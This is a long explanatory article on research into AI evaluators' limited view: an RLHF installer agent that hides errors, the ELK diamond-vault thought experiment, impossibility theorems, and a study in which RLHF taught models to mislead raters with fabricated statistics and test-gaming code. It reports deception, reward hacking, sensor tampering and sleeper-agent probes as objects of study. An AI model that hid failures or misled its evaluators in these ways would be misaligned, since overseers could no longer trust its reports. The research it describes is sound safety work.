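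The ambiguity depends on how varied the evaluator's beliefs are as well as on what they can see. A silent log could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. A completely empty log, which the agent leaves if it also skips the driver, could mean the same two things, but without the driver. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs, so both sets of ratings combine the two possibilities in the same proportions, and the learner can't work out the value of each. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was 50% likely for one log and 20% likely for the other, the learner could compare the ratings and work out both values. Emmons told Filan that the learner needs feedback on outcomes in sufficiently diverse proportions.

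To test the remedy, the team trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, using all 28 pairs of distinct runs, and then computed the best policy for each model. They set r = 1 and trained ten times in each condition, with the same result every time.

| Package, and its chance of installing | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
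| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Attempts CUDA openly | Stops (best policy) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a silent success | Skips NumPy | Default logging (best policy) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a silent success | Logs verbosely | Default logging (best policy) |

Modelling the belief produced the best policy in three of the four cases, but the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. In the second CUDA case, the feedback was still ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good outcome to luck.

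The team also varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty r to see where standard RLHF switches from one behaviour to the other. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold exactly. The NumPy results matched except at four settings, where the agent kept logging verbosely although the theory predicted it would skip the installation. Apart from those four settings, the experiments show that an ordinary learning procedure behaves as the algebra predicts, but they provide no evidence about people because the evaluator was a formula.

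### How much depends on the assumptions

Real evaluators don't calculate expected returns, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They consider the assumption generous to RLHF, since it lets the learner infer exact values from noisy choices, and they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. One of their examples supports this by letting the evaluator choose in any way. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. Action c is the best, and b is no better than a. Action b always looks the same to the evaluator as c does when it works, but c sometimes fails and produces the same result as a. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance of b and c, training selects b, which produces it every time. If the evaluator favours the look of a, training selects a. No pattern of choices leads to c, so the failure here comes from missing information rather than the evaluator's reasoning.

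Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is a much stronger requirement. In the example the belief is one number, but for a real computer it would be a probability for every possible sequence of states, and it would differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about the belief cause only small mistakes about the return, provided there is no ambiguity, but the size of the effect depends on the case. If the evaluator's trust in the NumPy example is 90% and the learner takes it to be 85%, the learner values NumPy at 5.3 instead of 5. If the trust is 10% and the learner takes it to be 5%, it values NumPy at 10 instead of 5.

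Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the computer. They deliberately exclude agents that describe their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. Many assistants do report on their own work, so in this respect the installer is an easy case.

A sceptic could call the example artificial, because nobody has to judge an installation by such a poor log. Showing the evaluator the commands would expose the discarded errors, and trying to run CUDA would reveal whether it works. The objection is fair, and Emmons himself recommended better tools for finding out what an agent did. Lang and colleagues reply that they kept the example simple to isolate one cause, and that they imagine the same problem arising in much larger systems whose logs run to thousands of lines. The example can't show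 how often evaluators of such systems miss the decisive line, or how suspicious they are when a log shows no output.

### From whole histories to features

The most direct sequel, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), addresses the need for a belief about every possible history. Lang and Forré assume instead that evaluators think in features, such as whether a program works. The true return is the sum of the features that are present, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The apparent return is the same sum over the features the evaluator believes are present.

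An invented case shows how a learner could use this. Suppose one kind of log leaves the evaluator 90% sure that a program works and 10% sure that it is broken, while another leaves them 50% sure of each. If a working program is worth 10 and a broken one −5, they rate the logs at 8.5 and 2.5. Taking 1.25 times the first belief and subtracting 0.25 times the second gives certainty that the program works. The same calculation on the ratings gives 1.25 × 8.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 10, which is the true value of a working program, although neither log made the evaluator certain. Lang and Forré prove that this method recovers the true return whenever such combinations of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. If both logs left the evaluator 90% sure, the method would fail.

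Their version can represent errors of judgement as well as errors of observation. For example, an evaluator may see an entire mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. In the model, this is a mistaken belief about a feature.

The learner still needs to know which features evaluators have in mind and what they believe about those features. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a richer set of features is enough, as long as a linear translation into the evaluator's features exists and agrees with the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might provide such a set. They don't test this idea experimentally, and it makes the safety of the result depend on how well those representations match what people care about.

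*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the gap between observed and true return in Lang and colleagues' model, but attributes evaluators' partial view to a lack of time and capacity to assess everything an agent did. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes Lang and colleagues' problem from that of users who mispredict how an AI's advice will turn out after the conversation ends.

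Lang and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't require modeling beliefs. A developer could combine many cheap ratings of partial logs with a few expensive ratings by people who inspect the whole machine. The evaluator could also ask the agent what it did, but this helps only if the agent answers truthfully.

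## The diamond vault whose cameras can be fooled

Developers can't easily train an AI to answer truthfully about things its evaluators can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, published the report that December. The thought experiment is meant for testing training methods on paper, by asking whether each one could still produce a system that hides a theft. Because the vault is imaginary, it provides no evidence of how often AI systems fool cameras.

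### An AI that plans by footage

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery that can stop thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates it. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A reward model trained on people's ratings scores this predicted footage. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best.

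The owner only has to recognise a good result, not understand the actions that produce it. But some sequences of actions let the robber take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the best plan for actually protecting the diamond keeps it in place 95% of the time, while the picture produces good footage 99.9% of the time, the search chooses the picture. Training could reinforce the simulated robot hand's false grasp only after the hand had made it by chance and people had approved it. The vault's AI can find its trick without ever having tried it, because the predictor predicts how good the result will look.

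The predictor can't reliably foresee that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless its calculations somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this information about the tampering "latent knowledge", and they call the problem of getting a system to report such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). They use "know" informally, for clear cases where the predictor's success depends on a plain fact, such as the diamond's absence, and the system can otherwise use the relevant words correctly.

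### Two reporters with the same training record

The proposed remedy is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The predictor first works out what is going on and then turns the result into video. The reporter reads the internal state from the first stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, evaluators reject the plan, even if the footage looks good and they don't know how the tampering would work.

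People have to supply the right answers for training, so they can use only situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. Developers would then hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers honestly when a stronger AI is in charge.

To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor works as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The variables range from small details, such as the voltage on a wire, to larger facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Given the earlier footage and the planned actions, the predictor calculates the probabilities of everything else and uses them to predict the later footage. People also model the world, but with different variables.

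One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of these places they belong to. The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone and gives that as its answer.

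Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer as follows.

| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| Training: a robber hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| Later: the AI hides the theft behind a flawless picture | No | No | Yes |

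Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, and both reporters get them all right, so they would still score equally with more examples of the same kind. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the flawless picture passes the reporter's check just as it fools the evaluators, and the search keeps choosing it.

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well only if the labels are perfect. Suppose evaluators label 10,000 cases and miss a convincing fake in 20 of them. The direct translator's answers then contradict 20 labels, while those of a human simulator that reproduces the evaluators' mistakes contradict none, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they first wanted a method that works with perfect labels.

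### Attempts to break the tie

The report is structured as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a world in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker's world may be unlikely, but it must be coherent, and the reporter's answer in it must be plainly wrong.

Adding more sensors, perhaps with many cameras watching one another, makes tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend it as a precaution. But the human simulator can reason from the new sensors too, so it still scores as well in training as a reporter that answers honestly. A simple visual aid was enough to expose the hovering robot hand, whereas the vault's security system searches for plans that pass whatever checks are in place, so the owner would have to keep adding sensors.

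A second approach is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the case wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets it right. Even the 'thorough' reporter would still miss an attack that relied on something no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

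AI assistants might teach people about transistors, and the operator could then include such attacks in the training data. The breaker replies that an AI that can teach may be far more expensive to train than one that only predicts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could be much more expensive to train than one that predicts how proteins fold. They want a solution that adds only a little to the cost of the original AI, and within that budget people may be unable to understand some of the predictor's knowledge, even with help. If so, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the budget allows would match every label and still miss the hidden attack.

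The builder can also leave the data alone and penalise one kind of reporter. With a penalty on complexity, training minimises

error + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the simpler one wins. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a way to find a few human concepts in the predictor, which sounds simpler. But the simulator's complexity doesn't depend on the predictor, and the translator's does. Suppose a simulator takes 100 units to describe. A translator might take 10 units if the predictor represents solid objects, 50 if it represents molecules and 200 if it represents the fields of fundamental physics. In the last case the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic, and that the physical world has only finite complexity,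 but they think other differences between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

Penalising computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to work out an answer, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The translator may lose this advantage if the predictor has 10^13 variables, since finding the answer among them could take longer than simulating a person. Still, Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a training set with questions so hard for the simulator that translation would always be quicker.

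In a related proposal, the builder penalises reporters that read late parts of the predictor's calculation. A theft happens before the camera records its aftermath, so the direct translator can answer early, while the human simulator seems to need the finished footage. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. The owner's belief is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter that works out only what the owner will believe can say "yes" early and receive a lower penalty than an honest one.

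The builder could instead check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter admits tampering only in the one where people can see it, something is wrong. But a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, and for some predictors this could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues describe their case against consistency checks as very far from watertight.

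### The prize contest

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training methods. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample published so far.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Most entries explored ideas the organisers had already considered.

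The largest group of winners proposed training a reporter whose answers help another AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could still help that AI by using its answers as a code, although they seem to contain only what a person could get from the footage. When the footage leaves a question open, perhaps even whether tampering occurred, the simulator can choose whichever answer fits the code. The other AI would learn a lot from these answers, even though they were false.

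Sam Marks's winning entry relied on sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a screen showing a safe diamond drops in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt it drops between two frames, so the camera doesn't catch it moving. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, but when asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes", while the direct translator answers "no" both times. Training could penalise such jumps. But a small change inside the predictor may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but can change its meaning from a safe diamond to a stolen one, so an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

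### How much does a conceivable failure prove?

A method that fails in the breaker's world may still work in ours. According to the contest announcement, such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and a counterexample doesn't show how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues defend the strict standard because methods that work on AI of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace them. They also say they can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to test one. This is a good reason to look for worst cases, but we shouldn't reject a method that works on existing systems just because it loses the game. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

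Training may also produce an honest translator without any special penalty. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already computed where the diamond is and the reporter may only need to read it off. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* is more pessimistic about a similar choice in language models, arguing that even training answers with no mistakes give a model no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they believe, so it might as well choose at random. That goes too far, because learning algorithms do favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Which reporter they would favour in a system with much more information than its evaluators is still an open question.

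Small experiments can only partly answer this. The Alignment Research Center proposed some toy vaults in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from later in 2022. It expected ordinary training to handle them, because the human simulator would probably be no easier to learn there than the direct translator. A method could therefore succeed on laboratory datasets modelled on the vault and still fail in the harder cases.

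Another assumption in the contest rules can be doubted. The Alignment Research Center asked contestants to allow for tampering that no later action would reveal, such as an AI disconnecting every camera and control from the real vault and connecting them to a convincing simulation. But an owner can walk into a real vault and test the diamond. If some practical test always exposes a fake, people can run it on a sample of cases and train the reporter on the results. The human simulator would get some of those cases wrong, which would break the tie.

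The defence is that a test reveals tampering only if people know to run it and the AI hasn't prepared for it. The rules also assume that undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, so practice on detectable cases might not help. This seems far-fetched for a single diamond, but it is easier to believe where people learn about the world only through instruments, or where the truth comes out too late to matter. Christiano and colleagues worry mainly about an AI that permanently takes power from humanity, and discovering the deception afterwards wouldn't undo that.

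### Flagging an unusual reason for a good picture

Direct translation is hard because the reporter has to express the information inside the predictor in human concepts. In its follow-up, the Alignment Research Center proposed avoiding this step with mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers check whether the predictor predicts a good picture for the usual reason, rather than asking where the diamond is.

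They start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really stayed in place. They look in the predictor's internal workings for an explanation of why it predicts a steady image in these cases. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts a good picture for a new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspicious, even if they can't tell what is different about it.

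Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. A diamond normally keeps its shape because its atoms withstand small disturbances, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to leave the atoms in the same arrangement.

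In the general version, f(x) is a number that measures some feature of the model's output for input x, such as how strongly it predicts a safe-looking diamond. E[f] is its average over the normal cases. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in normal cases, and how much from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This method looks for strange processing, which may occur even when the input seems ordinary.

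The method depends on a clean set of normal cases. If some of them contain tampering that nobody noticed, tampering becomes part of what counts as normal. Harmless changes could also raise a flag. If the owner installs a new kind of lighting, the diamond may appear on camera for a partly new reason, and someone would have to decide whether that reason is acceptable. A flag shows only that something has changed, so people may still need to understand the predictor to respond sensibly.

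In 2022 the plan also lacked its central part, an adequate definition of an explanation, and the Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would prove impossible. It suggested starting with easier problems. In one, an experimenter trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to produce large numbers when the input contains a secret trigger. A detector developed using only ordinary inputs then has to flag the triggered ones. The detector is easy to score because the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger.

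Another problem is set in a vault on a grid, where a robot can push a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. Two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate measures the weight on it. Diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate could produce the same readings as a safe diamond, so a detector would have to tell the two causes apart.

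### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into mathematics. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for facts, decisions and rewards. For the vault, let Y be whether the diamond is there, D the reporter's answer and E the evaluator's best guess about Y. The reward is

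U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise.

Evaluators can't reward an answer for matching a fact they don't observe, so Y can affect the reward only through E.

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman makes an honest but untruthful call when the linesman is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding truthful answers would then also reward honesty, but only if the evaluators recognise which answers are truthful.

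The paper's first main theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training are learnable, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the facts. Suppose the agent's model gives a 99% probability that the diamond is gone but a 90% probability that the evaluator will think it is there. Answering "there" earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for "gone". So every agent that maximizes reward in training gives the answer it expects from the evaluator instead of its own.

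Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the facts, "gone" earns 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so the honest answer earns more reward. The theorem also assumes that the answer affects only the reward. This assumption fits a reporter that people grade on recorded footage better than one whose answers decide what the vault does next.

The second theorem, which gives the paper its title, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept earns full reward in training, because that answer is also the honest one. In some new situation the evaluator is wrong, and so is the agent. A training method that treats all agents with a perfect training record alike may therefore produce this agent instead of an honest one.

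The paper's title claims more than its theorem proves. The theorem shows only that such a method may produce a dishonest agent, and gives no probability. It also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it could produce either. Given that assumption, they only need to show that a dishonest agent can have a perfect record. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours the honest agent, for example by penalising some feature of the dishonest one's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center had already advised contestants that better data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

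The formal version also leaves out a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues considered central, which is that the AI may not describe the world with the same concepts people use. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI share the same variables. The tie between the two reporters can therefore arise even without a mismatch of concepts, but the assumption also makes the tie easier to break. If the AI has a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, an honest reporter only has to look it up. The counterexample to the complexity penalty then no longer works, because it requires the honest reporter to carry out a long and complicated translation.

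## Language models and raters short of time

People who rate a chatbot's answers can usually read the whole answer but may have only a few minutes to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models against substitutes for such raters and found that real people considered the models' wrong answers far more convincing after this training. Other researchers have cited the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but a later re-examination found that the training code left out information needed to answer most of the reading questions.

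Wen and colleagues called the effect unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, meaning that a model becomes more convincing when wrong without its developers intending it. Most earlier studies of misleading models had produced the behaviour on purpose. Sharma and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to deceive people in the part of their study that used human readers, and Denison and colleagues (2024) used rewards designed to be hacked. Other cases were unintended but fooled nobody, such as a summariser that earned high scores for barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary training could produce a model that misleads real people. The dispute about their paper is mostly over whether the training was ordinary.

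### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

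The programming problems came from a collection called APPS. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the unit tests for the problem, about 34 on average. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Llama 2, which answered the questions, first learned to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study. DeepSeek-Coder, which wrote the programs, first learned to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. Reinforcement learning then adjusted each model to earn a higher training reward.

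Wen and colleagues used two different reward models for the questions, in separate runs. One was specific to the task and was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments, which Khan and colleagues (2024) had collected from evaluators who had no time limit. The other was a general model trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

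For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's scores later correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule therefore imitated these people's judgements fairly well, although it was not trained on human ratings.

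### What the evaluators accepted

Thirty-five people judged the answers to the reading questions. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per item with the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the program. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model or submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the average visitor to a rating website, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

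For each task, the evaluators judged outputs produced before and after the reinforcement learning on 250 problems, without knowing which outputs were which. Nobody judged the same problem twice. Evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Errors by evaluators | False positive rate |
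|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, and Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Here it is calculated only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between two wrong outputs on the same problem.

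The published figures also show where the extra approval went. Evaluators err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. As shares of all outputs, the quantities therefore satisfy

approval + errors = correctness + 2 × (wrong outputs approved).

With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, raters' errors rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The share of outputs that were wrong but approved must therefore have risen by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all the additional approval.

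With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' errors rose much more than approval did. If correctness stayed the same, the share of wrong answers approved rose by about 11 points, and the share of right answers approved fell by about 5. The evaluators' error rate was above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of these errors came from indecision, because "not sure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was right.

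Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few unusually gullible people could not have produced these results. Statistical tests on the individual changes gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and is based on ten people. Laziness doesn't explain the errors either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

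Wen and colleagues didn't include a group with more time, so they can't say how many of the errors were due to time pressure. The people who originally determined the correct answers had no time limit, which suggests that more time would help. But they were answering the questions themselves rather than judging a persuasive argument for one of the options.

One control shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect with every reward. Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, so evaluators missed part of the gain. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, training had improved the model's choices but not its explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

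### How the wrong answers became convincing

The models already made things up before reinforcement learning, but their inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer they were meant to support. After the training, they made things up more convincingly. In one reading question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

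The trained model also chose real text more persuasively. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both the trained and untrained models wrongly answered aliens and quoted the story. An evaluator noticed that the untrained model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the trained model's quotation as sufficient evidence. Checking that the quotation was real would not have caught the error, because the problem was what the model had left out.

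Training removed other warning signs. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, so the evaluator could tell that something was wrong. The trained model stuck to its answer, and its faulty reasoning about cause and effect was harder to spot. Its arguments had become more consistent without its answers becoming more accurate. An evaluator could reasonably reward that consistency, because it is normally a virtue in an argument.

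In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The training reward explains this, because it was given for passing two simple tests, and a program that passes those is likely to pass a few more of the same kind. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but it could have produced these results without representing the evaluators.

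The trained model also avoided mistakes that people habitually look for. One problem was to determine whether a cinema cashier could give every customer change. The untrained model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers even at the front of the queue, where there were no previous customers, and the evaluator saw the fault by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

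The code had become harder to read too. The trained model's wrong programs had more tangled branches and loops, and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader check a program one step at a time. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The reward didn't penalise readable code, so this change needs another explanation.

### A probe that did not detect the errors

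When people can't catch a model's errors by reading its output, examining what the model computes might help. This is the hope behind research on eliciting latent knowledge, and Wen and colleagues tried a simple method of this kind, called a probe. A probe is a small detector that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers its network computes while processing text) and estimates whether something is wrong.

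MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had used such a detector on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them had earlier trained deliberately to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded a model's activations for two short exchanges, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the detector measures how far the activations for a new program lie along it. On the sleeper agent, it ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

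Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. This probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing, even though choosing the best setting should have favoured it. They concluded that naturally arising sophistry can differ in kind from deliberately induced sophistry, so a detector tested only on induced sophistry may give false confidence.

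Naboulsi (2026) concludes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a detector's failure to transfer from one task to another doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable signal. A different probe, trained on examples from that model, might find one.

There may also have been little for the probe to find. A trigger switches a sleeper agent between two modes of behaviour, so its activations should differ between them. The programming model wrote many wrong programs because it couldn't write correct ones, and its training didn't require it to compute which were wrong. In the diamond vault, by contrast, the predictor has to take the theft into account to predict the footage correctly. The failed probe is therefore weak evidence about whether honest reporting is possible in a model that does compute the relevant fact.

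### What the models could not read

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, appeared in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They at first admired the original study and wanted to extend it to feedback from AI systems. When they re-ran its code on the reading questions with the general reward model, they got broadly the same pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling somewhat. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

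Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The program gave the policy only the beginning of each passage, within a limit of 482 tokens. Some shortening was unavoidable because many passages are longer than the 4,096 tokens Llama 2 can process, but the limit was less than an eighth of that. The researchers asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the shortened passages still contained enough to determine the right answer. In about 86 to 88% of cases, its answer was no. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full passages.

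Both reward models for the reading questions had a larger gap in their input. They received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but none of the passage, so they could not check quotations and had no direct way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Suppose that in the training data for such a reward model, 70% of the arguments with a quotation support the right answer, compared with 50% of those without one. The reward model can then learn to treat quotations as a sign of correctness. If the policy quotes in 20% of its arguments, the average predicted correctness is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%. If it learns to put a quotation in every argument, the prediction rises to 70%. But a reward model without the passage can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so the policy can get the higher score by inventing them while its accuracy stays at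 50%.

The evaluator of the software installer was in a similar position, with a log to rate but no access to what had happened on the machine. In the reading experiment, the judge used in training had no passage, so an observation error was built into the training. Arguments selected to impress that judge also impressed the evaluators in the final test, who had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so their mistakes were judgement errors.

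### What happened with the whole passage

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that could take much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model received instructions about which quotations to trust.

With all three changes, the training reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The critique's training curves also show a large gain, but from 36% to 70%. The trained model also stopped answering nearly every question with the same letter.

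To find out how much the passages had contributed, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But the reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not come back.

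That result conflicts with the claim in Chandna and colleagues' summary that the reward hacking in the original simulation was entirely due to the missing information. If that were so, removing the information again should have brought the reward hacking back. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but the researchers didn't test these separately. They argue that the original finding looks fragile either way, since a change of model or a modest change of prompt was enough to make the reward hacking disappear. This is reasonable, but it is a different claim from saying that the missing information caused it.

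Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also misses part of what Wen and colleagues measured. In the original study with the general reward model, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its arguments become more persuasive would show the same effect. Only a study with human evaluators could detect this, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one.

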